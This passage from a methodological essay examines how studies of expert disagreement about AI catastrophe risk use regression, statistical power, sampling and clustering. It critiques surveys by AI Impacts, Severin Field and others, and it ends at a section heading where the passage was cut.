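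The fourth indicator changed when it moved to the platforms. In the study, a positive answer required both the deaths and the poor response. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) takes the deaths as given, so forecasters predict only whether the response will fall short. Its forecast had reached 80% by October 2025. That figure is compatible with the superforecasters' 6%, because someone can think a disaster unlikely and still expect a poor response to it. A "no" in the study included every future without such a disaster, but on Manifold it covers only disasters that get an adequate response. The Manifold pair alone is not enough to calculate a VOI, because it leaves out the most likely outcome, that no such disaster happens.

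### What dates and wording leave out

An expert's concern can also change when someone turns it into a question with a definite answer. One interviewee in the study by McCaslin and colleagues was concerned about a lack of progress by 2030 on regulation and public debate about AI. The resulting question was whether global private investment in AI would exceed $500 billion and keep growing while fewer than 70% of people in a typical country considered the development of AI mostly bad. Governments could pass strict laws on AI without affecting the answer. The interviewee's original concern may therefore still be a crux even if such a question scores badly.

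The question about people losing access to services lost two conditions in the same way. The expert who proposed it had in mind an event that caused significant harm and led to an inadequate response, but the final wording required neither. Each forecaster therefore had to imagine what would follow. On average, the experts who scored the question would nearly double their estimates of the probability of extinction if the event happened.

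A reader of the study's online summary found this surprising, since a visible failure might push governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did might not expect such an event to provoke a strong response. It added that deadlier warning events had lowered the concerned group's estimates in the 2023 collaboration. Two people who agree about AI can give opposite answers if they differ on how strongly governments would respond.

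The two groups may also have read the question about aligned AI by 2070 differently. If no AI was both generally capable and aligned by then, the experts' estimates would rise by about half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that nobody had built a generally capable AI at all.

Better wording can't help with a belief that no event will settle. Suppose two people agree on the chance of every path in the table about software and growth, but one distrusts theoretical arguments about AI, so each of their figures in the last column is a tenth of the other person's. Their overall estimates are 7.4% and 0.74%. A researcher who compared their trees would find the whole disagreement in that column, but no earlier event to investigate there. The researcher could ask whether a panel of experts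 will endorse the theoretical arguments by 2030, but someone who distrusts the arguments may also distrust the panel.

McCaslin and colleagues' interviewers sometimes began by asking people for the "driving forces" behind their views. The answers could have included beliefs such as how much to trust theory, but this was only a warm-up, and the tree itself had to consist of events. To study how much people trust theory, researchers have to ask about it directly and compare many people's answers with their estimates of catastrophe.

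## What can regression show with a small sample of experts?

Researchers usually use regression to compare people's trust in theory, or any other belief, with their catastrophe estimates. Regression works best with a large sample, but few people have thought hard about AI catastrophe. Eight superforecasters scored the questions from the interviews, and 22 people took part in the 2023 collaboration.

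### The equation and its coefficients

The researcher turns each belief into a number, such as 1 for "expects C by 2060" and 0 for "does not", or a score from 1 to 5 for trust in theory. The equation is then:

estimate = a + b₁ × belief₁ + b₂ × belief₂ + … + error

The usual method, least squares, chooses the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For the invented sample of 100 people that included Vera, with membership of AI-risk circles as the second predictor, it gives:

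estimate = 5% + 0 × (expects C) + 15 points × (belongs to the circles)

Two people who agree about timing but differ in membership therefore give estimates 15 points apart on average, though joining the circles would not necessarily raise anyone's estimate. When a predictor is a date, the coefficient is the average difference in estimates per year. A coefficient of −0.2 points would mean that people who expect human-level AI in 2060 give estimates four points lower, on average, than people who expect it in 2040.

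Researchers often report a correlation, r, because it doesn't depend on the units. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in estimates that a straight line through the data accounts for. A belief that has a correlation of 0.3 with the estimates accounts for 9% of their variation, and some of that 9% may be due to other beliefs that usually accompany it.

### Percentages, odds or ranks

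Before fitting anything, the researcher has to decide how to express the estimates. Suppose ten people give these answers:

- Five who expect C: 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%
- Five who do not: 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 0.001%

Apart from the last person in each list, the two groups are identical. With a single yes-or-no belief, the coefficient is just the difference between the groups' averages, which can be calculated on three scales:

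| Scale | All ten people | Without the person at 90% | Without the person at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 18.0 points higher | 1.8 points higher | 16.2 points higher |
| Log odds | Odds 15.5 times as high | Odds 5.9 times as high | Odds 2.6 times as high |
| Rank, from 1 to 10 | 1.8 places higher | 0.9 places higher | 0.9 places higher |

The coefficient is zero on every scale if the people at 90% and 0.001% are left out. On the probability scale, nearly the whole result comes from the person at 90%, and the person at 0.001% hardly matters because 0.001% and 2% are only about two percentage points apart. On the log-odds scale, the person at 0.001% matters most because 2% is about two thousand times as large as 0.001%. Ranks limit the influence of both people but discard the distances between estimates, so 90% counts as one place above 20%, just as 21% would.

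Estimates this extreme do occur. During the 2023 collaboration, the skeptical group's lowest estimate rose from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%. On a log-odds scale, that increase is larger than the initial gap between the two groups' medians. A regression on log odds could depend more on how one skeptic expressed near-certainty than on the disagreement it was supposed to explain.

The log odds of 0% are undefined. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 25% of respondents gave a 0% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, while 48% gave at least 10%, according to Vox. A researcher who wants to use log odds must either drop the zeros, which removes many of the least worried people, or replace them with a small number. If zeros are ten percentage points more common in one group than in another, replacing them with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% doubles the ratio between the groups' geometric mean odds.

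Very small estimates also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that the research team behind the 2022 tournament asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. The answers were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other improbable events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but a finding that appears only in log-odds or only in percentage points still deserves some suspicion.

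### How large a correlation a study can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. The smallest correlation that n people can reveal by these standards is approximately:

r = tanh((1.96 + 0.84) / √(n − 3))

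The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The tanh function undoes a transformation that gives correlations a sampling error of about 1/√(n − 3), regardless of how strong the correlation is. For 22 people, dividing the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 by √19 gives 0.64, and tanh(0.64) is 0.57.

The sample sizes below come from real studies, but the other figures are calculated from those sizes, not reported by the studies. The 111 experts took part in Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which sorted people into worldview types. The last column shows the average share of the variation in estimates that five irrelevant predictors would appear to explain.

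| People | Study | Smallest detectable correlation | Apparent fit from five irrelevant predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Superforecasters who scored the interview questions | 0.85 | 71% |
| 22 | The 2023 collaboration | 0.57 | 24% |
| 111 | Field's survey | 0.26 | 5% |
| 1,321 | General extinction question, AI Impacts 2023 | 0.08 | 0.4% |

A study of eight people can reliably detect a link between a belief and their estimates only if the belief accounts for nearly three quarters of the variation in those estimates. With 22 people, the threshold is about a third. A belief with a correlation of 0.3 might be well worth knowing about, but a study of 22 people has only about a 27% chance of detecting it. The belief could therefore still matter a good deal even if such a study finds nothing.

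A significant result from a small study is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose the true correlation between trust in theory and catastrophe estimates is 0.2, and many teams each survey 22 people. About one team in seven will get a significant result. A correlation must be at least 0.42 to be significant in a sample that small, so each of these teams will report a figure more than twice the true one, and their average will be about 0.5. Even if no team makes a mistake, anyone who reads only the significant results will think trust in theory accounts for about a quarter of the variation in estimates, when it accounts for 4%.

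The margins of error give a better idea of what such a study can show. If the correlation between a belief and estimates of catastrophe is 0.5 among 22 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.76, so the belief could be almost irrelevant to the estimates or the main influence on them.

### Fit by chance

The last column of the table shows the effect of adding predictors. Least squares uses any coincidence in the sample to reduce the errors, so adding a predictor never worsens the fit, even if the predictor is irrelevant, such as each person's house number. On average, k irrelevant predictors account for k / (n − 1) of the variation in a sample of n people, so five account for 5/21, or 24%, in a sample of 22. With 21 predictors, the equation would normally fit all 22 estimates perfectly but be useless for predicting a 23rd.

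Choosing predictors after seeing the data makes this worse. The 2023 collaboration had 37 crux questions. If a researcher tested 37 questions that were unrelated to the catastrophe estimates and to each other, there would be an 85% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95³⁷). A regression on the five best would explain far more of the variance in the estimates than the 24% expected from five irrelevant predictors chosen in advance.

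A researcher can guard against this by naming a few predictors in advance, or by fitting the equation to some respondents and testing it on the rest. Neither helps much with 22 people. Splitting them in half leaves only 11 for the test, and one unusual respondent among those 11 can make a good equation look bad.

### What the published surveys compare

AI Impacts' surveys have easily enough respondents for regression on beliefs. In the 2023 round, though, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares extinction estimates mainly by people's backgrounds:

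| Groups compared | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|
| Academia / industry | 5% / 5% |
| First degree in Asia / North America / Europe | 10% / 5% / 5% |
| Had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject / "little" or "very little" | 9% / 5% |

The 2024 preprint gives no margins of error for these medians, and a doubled median makes the difference in answers look larger than it is. People favour round numbers, so a small shift in their answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. For instance, the median doubled between the wordings about AI in general and about losing control of AI, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10% differed by at most about ten percentage points.

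In 2023, the general version of the question had a mean answer of 16.2% (standard deviation 23%, 1,321 people), and the loss-of-control version had a mean of 19.4% (standard deviation 26%, 661 people). The difference is 3.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 5.5. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the wording itself produced this difference. In 2022, when about 150 people answered each version, the difference was 4.8 points, but its interval ran from −0.6 to 10.2, so it could have been chance. A belief with a regression coefficient of three points would matter about as much as this change of wording.

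People who have thought more about the subject seem to give higher estimates, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In one table in the preprint, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These figures contradict others in the same paper. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, yet the paper gives it as 5%. Only 38% of all respondents gave at least 10%, and the two groups in the table would account for nearly all of them, leaving almost none among the roughly 970 people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount or did not say. The comparison between medians of 9% and 5% is safer to use.

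Even that comparison doesn't show which causes which. As the paper points out, thinking about advanced AI may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it.

Region could be a confounder, like membership of the circles in the sample that included Vera. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and gave a higher median chance of extinction. But the pattern didn't hold on a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines, where respondents from Asia and North America gave the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome, 5%, and those from Asia gave a higher chance of an extremely good one.

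One of the paper's comparisons does involve a belief, which is whether good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. Of the 68.3% of respondents who thought they were, 48.4% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Across all respondents the figure was 57.8%, which implies about 78% for the remaining respondents. But each person had divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who puts more on the good outcomes has less left for the extremely bad one, so the comparison partly measures the same answer twice. The link is still weaker than one might expect, because many people gave substantial chances to both extremes.

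AI Impacts has probably collected enough data for better tests. In 2023 it asked 1,714 people when machines would outperform humans at every task, and about half of all respondents received the general extinction question. Since it assigned questions at random, roughly 850 people should have answered both, enough to detect a correlation of 0.10. About 330 should have answered the extinction question and also judged whether AI systems in 2043 will take actions to gain power, enough to detect a correlation of 0.15. Researchers would learn more about beliefs from a regression on these answers than from any of the comparisons by background.

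In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. These medians suggest that a regression with "AI expert" as a predictor would give a coefficient of 2.6 percentage points, or about an eightfold increase in the odds. That coefficient would combine all the differences between the two groups, including their training, their forecasting records and whatever drew the experts to the subject. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, so some of the experts may have been worried before they became experts.

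Other surveys of AI researchers add less. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) contacted authors from two leading conferences in 2019, and 373 people answered its question about the long-run impact of human-level machines, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers about their attitudes to AI. Portfolio reports that only 3% of respondents in a survey of that size named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That figure measures people's priorities rather than their probability estimates. Someone who puts extinction at 10% can still name misinformation first, so a regression on people's main concerns would not explain their catastrophe estimates.

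### Who answers

A large sample reduces random error but not the bias that nonresponse can cause. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15% for its 2023 survey and 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

The organisation checked fairly carefully whether worried people were more likely to take part. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people with first degrees in Asia at 84%. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median chance of extinction as the whole sample, 5%. Campaigners about AI risk are therefore unlikely to have produced the 5% figure.

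But these checks concern the median, and a sample can have the right median and the wrong correlation. Take an invented population of 1,000 researchers in which expecting AI soon has nothing to do with giving a high catastrophe estimate. Suppose that people whose two answers fit a familiar story, either "soon and dangerous" or "distant and harmless", find the subject more interesting and reply twice as often:

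| Belief and estimate | Researchers | Response rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI soon, high estimate | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| AI soon, low estimate | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| AI later, high estimate | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| AI later, low estimate | 250 | 20% | 50 |

The overall response rate is 15%, as in 2023. Half of the respondents give high estimates, as in the population, so checking typical estimates wouldn't reveal a problem. But 67% of respondents who expect AI soon give high estimates, compared with 33% of the others. This produces a correlation of 0.33 that doesn't exist in the population. Inviting ten times as many people would make the measured correlation more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

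Nonresponse can also distort the share of high estimates without distorting the correlation between estimates and views on timing. If experts with high estimates replied twice as often as the others, whatever they thought about timing, two thirds of respondents would give high estimates instead of half, but the correlation would correctly be zero.

Checking respondents' backgrounds can't show which of these has happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 91% of its respondents and 89% of its non-respondents were male. The two groups were similar in gender, but nobody knows what the non-respondents believed.

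### Who receives an invitation

Researchers can also distort a correlation by selecting participants based on their estimates. The 2023 collaboration selected people this way, recruiting those with very high and very low estimates. Suppose a belief has a correlation of 0.30 with catastrophe estimates in a large population, and both follow bell curves on the scale the researcher uses. The table shows what the researcher would find, on average, in three samples. The coefficient is the difference in estimates, in population standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on the belief.

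| People in the sample | Correlation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The highest and lowest tenths by estimate | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| The highest tenth only | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Interviewing only the most and least worried people leaves out the many people whose beliefs and estimates are both moderate. The belief then appears to account for 24% of the variation in estimates instead of 9%, and its coefficient is nearly three times too large. Interviewing only very worried people has the opposite effect, because their estimates differ too little for the belief to explain much.

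A correlation of 0.49 is easier to detect than one of 0.30, so choosing extreme groups gives a researcher with money for only 22 interviews a better chance of noticing that the belief matters at all. But it would be a mistake to report 0.49 as though it described AI experts in general.

The 2023 recruitment caused a further problem, because nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and all 11 concerned participants were experts. If none of the concerned participants was also a superforecaster, being one has a correlation of 0.83 with belonging to the skeptical group. That correlation is highly statistically significant in a sample of 22, but it mostly reflects how the researchers recruited participants. Any belief that is common among superforecasters and rare among the experts whom the researchers' contacts recommended would also correlate strongly with low estimates, even if it had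 never influenced anyone's estimate.

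## Do respondents fall into distinct worldview types?

Regression treats each belief as a separate quantity, but beliefs about AI often go together. Someone who thinks people will always be able to switch AI off may also think that it will never have goals of its own. Beliefs can be related in this way without people falling into distinct types. But if each expert does hold one of a few such outlooks, a researcher could explain catastrophe estimates by identifying each person's outlook, without needing a coefficient for every belief.

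### Grouping beliefs and grouping people

Suppose two samples of eight people rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement is that future AI systems will be mere tools, and the other is that people can always turn them off. All the answers are invented:

| Person | Sample A: tools | Sample A: turn off | Sample B: tools | Sample B: turn off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
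| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The correlation between the two statements is 0.8 in both samples. But Sample A consists of two groups with nobody in between, while most people in Sample B are near the middle.

Methods that group beliefs rely on correlations, so they can't distinguish these samples. A correlation network links any two statements whose correlation exceeds some threshold, and it would look the same for both samples. Factor analysis explains correlations by assuming that people's answers reflect their positions on one or more underlying scales, such as general confidence that people can control AI, and it would find the same scale in both.

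Methods that group people compare one person's answers with another's. In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the answers, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until nobody changes group. Latent class analysis assumes that each person belongs to one of K hidden classes and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer:

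P(answers) = π₁ × P(answers | class 1) + … + π_K × P(answers | class K)

Here π₁ is the share of people in class 1, and so on. Within a class, the model treats a person's answers to different questions as independent, so any correlation between answers in the whole sample comes from the mixture of classes. The analysis then gives each person a probability of belonging to each class.

When set to produce two groups, k-means separates the two camps in Sample A, and this split accounts for 90% of the variation in answers. It also divides Sample B into two groups, which account for 48%. One solution separates persons 1 to 3 from the rest, and an equally good one separates persons 6 to 8 from the rest. Persons 4 and 5, who answered 3 to everything, can end up in either group, depending on the algorithm's starting positions.

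### Field's two viewpoints

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey that Severin Field emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 111 people who replied, about 10%, rated nine statements from 1 to 5. Field based the statements on objections to AI safety that came up in the researcher Vael Gates's 42 interviews with AI experts.

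Respondents also said how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety concepts was scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people. Another was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Respondents then said when they thought people should build AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

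Field concluded that experts cluster into two viewpoints, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The table shows the five statements behind them:

| Statement | Viewpoint | Share who agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
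| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who held the tool viewpoint's beliefs also tended to want advanced AI sooner and to know less about AI safety. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

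### What the correlations support

The viewpoints in Field's article come from a correlation network that joins two items if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The article describes no step in which Field sorted people into groups. As with Samples A and B, such a network can look the same whether or not people form two camps.

Suppose respondents split evenly into two camps, the camps' average answers to every statement are 1.15 standard deviations apart, and answers to different statements are uncorrelated within each camp. Each pair of statements would then have a correlation of 0.25. But a single continuous scale would produce the same correlations if answers to each statement had a correlation of 0.5 with people's positions on the scale.

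The published percentages suggest that many respondents did not fit neatly into either viewpoint. Of those surveyed, 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which Field assigns to opposite viewpoints.

Chance probably explains only a few of the lines in the network. The nine statements, eight concepts and preferred date make 18 variables, or 153 pairs. If none of these were related, about eight pairs would pass the 5% significance test. Also requiring a correlation of at least 0.25 would reduce that to about one pair if all 111 people answered, or about three if only the 87 who reached the last part of the survey did. But Field chose the nine statements because they had the strongest correlations, so those correlations are probably somewhat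 exaggerated.

The evidence on familiarity is weaker. The correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and with 111 people its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.40 to −0.05. Among respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought AI would remain a tool, compared with 41% of the others. Only about 23 people were in the first group, and a gap this large would arise by chance roughly three times in ten.

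A few safety researchers may account for much of the link between familiarity and concern. There were almost certainly seven of them, because every mean the article prints for them is a multiple of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example, and 4.71 is 33/7). Most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded Field's work. They knew the safety concepts much better than other respondents and were much less likely to call the risks overstated. If they rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.16 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated both among the safety researchers and among the other respondents.

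Field suggests that some experts are skeptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it. That may be true of some, but others may have learned the research because they were already worried. Similarly, the AI Impacts respondents who had thought more about the subject may have done so because they were worried.

A more basic problem with using the viewpoints to explain catastrophe estimates is that one of the tool viewpoint's beliefs, that catastrophic risks are overstated, is itself a judgment of the risk. If people who hold the viewpoint are less worried, that is partly true by definition. Suppose a researcher scores people by averaging their answers to the three tool statements, and each pair of statements has a correlation of 0.3. The score would have a correlation of 0.73 with thinking the risks overstated, or 0.37 if that statement were left out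 of the score.

Despite its title, the article reports no catastrophe estimates from Field's respondents and describes no question asking for a numerical probability. Agreement that the risks are overstated is a poor substitute for an estimate, because it depends on what people think others are claiming. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe might agree after hearing a colleague say 50%, but disagree if the colleague had said zero.

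### Finding groups in a continuum

Running k-means on Field's data would not show whether the two types exist, because the researcher chooses the number of groups. Suppose confidence in human control of AI follows a bell curve. If the researcher chooses two groups, k-means will split the curve in the middle. The groups' averages will be 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the split will account for 64% of the variation. A test of whether the groups differ in confidence would be highly significant in any reasonably large sample, but only because the algorithm used confidence to separate them.

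The silhouette score is a common check on whether groups are real. For each person, it compares the average distance to members of their own group (a) with the average distance to members of the nearest other group (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means a person is much closer to their own group than to any other, and a score of 0 means they are on the border between two groups. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2022) simulated data with and without groups and counted an average score of at least 0.5 as evidence of groups. None of the 100 datasets without groups reached that level.

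In those datasets, though, the two measurements were unrelated. When beliefs are strongly correlated, people's answers lie close to a line, and the score can suggest groups that don't exist. For example, cutting a single bell curve in half gives an average silhouette of about 0.55, which would pass the test.

Plotting people's positions on the underlying scale can give better evidence. Two humps with a gap between them would suggest two types, but a single hump wouldn't rule them out, because two equally large groups with bell-shaped answers produce two humps only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

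Another approach is to fit both a latent class model and a continuous-scale model to the same answers and see which does better. A fair comparison has to penalise the model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, since these improve the fit even when they reflect nothing real. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this, and a lower value is better:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × ln(sample size)

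Types should also reappear in a new sample and help predict catastrophe estimates. If estimates rise steadily as people become less confident in human control, with no jump between types, then a person's level of confidence explains their estimate, and knowing their type doesn't improve the prediction.

### How many people clustering needs

More respondents help less in clustering than in regression. What matters most is how far apart the groups are. Dalmaijer and colleagues measure this distance by combining the differences on all the questions, each in standard deviations:

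Δ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

If two groups are one standard deviation apart on each of nine statements, Δ is √9, or 3. The table shows how often two methods detected two equally large groups among 80 simulated people. One is k-means, and the other is c-means, which allows a person to belong partly to each group:

| Distance between groups (Δ) | k-means | c-means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 12% |
| 3 | 22% | 91% |
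| 4 | 98% | 100% |

Mixture models, the family that includes latent class analysis, did about as well as c-means. Larger samples did not help k-means find groups that were too close together. At a distance of 3, it detected them 55% of the time with 20 people and 22% of the time with 80, probably because silhouette scores vary more in small samples, so some pass by chance.

Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 people in each expected group, so Field's sample was large enough to look for two groups of similar size, but the groups may be too close together to detect. The two hypothetical camps that would produce correlations of 0.25 are 1.15 standard deviations apart on each of the five statements in the network, for an overall separation (Δ) of about 2.6. With 80 people, k-means would usually miss them, while c-means or a mixture model would have a better chance. These are rough guides,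 because the simulations used continuous measurements and Field's respondents chose from five answers.

Rare types are harder to find. When one group made up only 10% of the sample, k-means and c-means could detect it only when the groups were about 5 apart. Of the people who told Field what they worked on, only seven (9%) were safety researchers. Their average answers to the nine statements were about 2.7 away from those of academics, and some of that distance is probably chance because the group was so small. A sample with the same mix of careers would need 215 to 320 people to include 20 to 30 safety researchers.

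### Surveys that did sort people

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied latent class analysis to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 US adults from August 2024. They used six questions about specific worries, such as job losses and the misuse of personal information, and three about people's general excitement or concern, trust in AI and views on regulation. They settled on four classes:

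| Class | Share of adults | Typical answer about specific worries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with about half "not at all" or "not too" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |

The classes that Rafe and colleagues identify look very much like steps on a single scale from low to high concern, although they conclude that Americans form distinct groups instead. Members' answers to other questions follow the same order. For example, 46% of Moderate Skeptics distrust AI with important decisions, compared with 68% of Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of the Extreme Alarm class.

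The fit statistics don't show that there are four types either. BIC was still falling at seven classes, the largest number tried, as one would expect if the classes were approximating a continuous scale. Rafe and colleagues chose four because the improvements became smaller after that and the smallest of five classes would have contained only 1.5% of the sample. Within classes, answers to 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still related, although the model assumes they are independent.

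They did not fit a continuous model for comparison. A standard one for these nine questions would need 39 parameters, compared with 123 for the four-class model. With 5,255 people, BIC's penalty for extra parameters would favor the continuous model by about 720 points, though the four-class model might still have the better BIC by fitting the answers more closely.

The best evidence against a single scale comes from a question about whether AI or people drive better, which Rafe and colleagues did not use to form the classes. Moderate Skeptics favoured human drivers most, ahead of the two more worried classes. The researchers attribute this to distrust of AI, which they say is second-highest among Moderate Skeptics, but their figures rank that class third of four. A single scale could also produce this pattern if opinions of AI drivers didn't change steadily with concern.

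The number of types also depends on what researchers ask. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues applied the same method to a survey of 2,700 US adults but grouped respondents by the benefits they saw in AI as well as the risks. Rafe and colleagues report that this earlier analysis found five groups, and that the largest, with 33.3% of respondents, was negative about AI.

Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, divided US-based AI scientists into segments by the risks and benefits they saw in the technology. On average, the scientists saw about as much risk as the public did but more benefit. The segments can't explain why some scientists see more risk than others, because Bao used perceived risk to create them.

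A study can avoid this circularity by leaving the opinion it wants to explain out of the sorting. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) sorted Latin American respondents into four classes by demographics, views on the economy and politics, and trust in institutions, but not by fear of AI. It then compared fear of AI across the classes in each of four survey years between 2017 and 2023 and found small but robust differences. A study of experts could similarly sort them by their beliefs about AI, leaving out their catastrophe estimates and any other judgments of the risk.

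### Types drawn from published writings

Some typologies don't use survey data at all. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, read experts' public statements and divided their views into three doctrines:

- **Dominance:** whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else.
- **Extinction:** people will lose control of AI far more capable than themselves, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
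- **Replacement:** AI will take over much of the work that people do, but without giving anyone such power or ending civilisation.

This division shows a difference that Field's two viewpoints do not. Supporters of the dominance and replacement doctrines both expect people to stay in control, but only dominance supporters expect AI to become powerful enough to overturn the world order. The two groups might give similar catastrophe estimates for quite different reasons.

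Published statements can't show how common each doctrine is, since experts who write about the future of AI may differ from those who don't. The extinction doctrine is also defined by the outcome it predicts, so it can't explain why its supporters give high estimates.

Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts don't fit a single category. They consider Yann LeCun, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Leopold Aschenbrenner fairly clear cases, but quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to illustrate both the dominance and the replacement doctrines. They also note that he has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10% to 25%. Sorting him into one type would leave out much of what he has said about the risk.

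The typology is more useful as a source of hypotheses. Supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether people can control it. If beliefs about control drive catastrophe estimates, experts who share those expectations but disagree about control should give very different estimates. Researchers could test this by asking experts about speed, power and control separately, without assigning anyone to a doctrine.

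## Can the effects of beliefs that go together be told apart?

Asking experts separately about speed, power and control won't show how each belief affects their estimates if nearly everyone who holds one also holds the others. For example, people who think AI will soon exceed human abilities may also think that it will acquire its own goals and that society will respond badly. If people with all three beliefs give high catastrophe estimates, a researcher still can't tell which belief raises the estimates, or whether any of them does.

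### Too few people who disagree with themselves

Suppose 100 people say whether they expect AI to exceed humans soon and whether they expect it to have its own goals. The answers, which are invented, have a correlation of 0.8:

| | Expect AI to have its own goals | Do not expect this |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to exceed humans soon | 45 people | 5 people |
| Do not expect this | 5 people | 45 people |

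Researchers can use the 90 people who hold both beliefs or neither to show that the pair goes with higher estimates, but they need the other ten, who hold only one of the two, to tell which belief matters.

A regression on these answers has the same difficulty. The standard error of a coefficient measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to the next. With two predictors, a correlation of r between them multiplies each standard error by 1/√(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.8 therefore makes each standard error about 1.67 times as large as it would be if the beliefs were uncorrelated. Suppose the estimates of people with the same beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In a sample of 100 people, the correlation would raise the standard error from 4 points to 6.7, and the researcher would need about 278 people to bring it back to 4.

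If each belief really adds eight points to a person's estimate, a typical 95% confidence interval for either coefficient would run from −5 to 21 points, so the researcher couldn't rule out that the belief has no effect. But people with both beliefs would give estimates about 16 points higher than people with neither, with an interval from 8 to 24. The regression would show clearly that the two beliefs together matter, but not how much each contributes. The coefficients might be 15 points for timing and one for AI's goals in one sample, and the reverse in another sample from the same population.

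If the belief about society's response is added and has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others, the standard errors rise to 7.4 points. The researcher could combine all three beliefs into a single score and measure its effect precisely, but this would not show the separate effect of each belief.

Answers in published surveys don't seem to be this closely related. The weakest links in the network in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* are correlations of 0.25, which would increase standard errors by only about 3%. But poor questions can make closely related beliefs look almost unrelated, which causes a more serious problem.

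### What a poorly measured belief leaves behind

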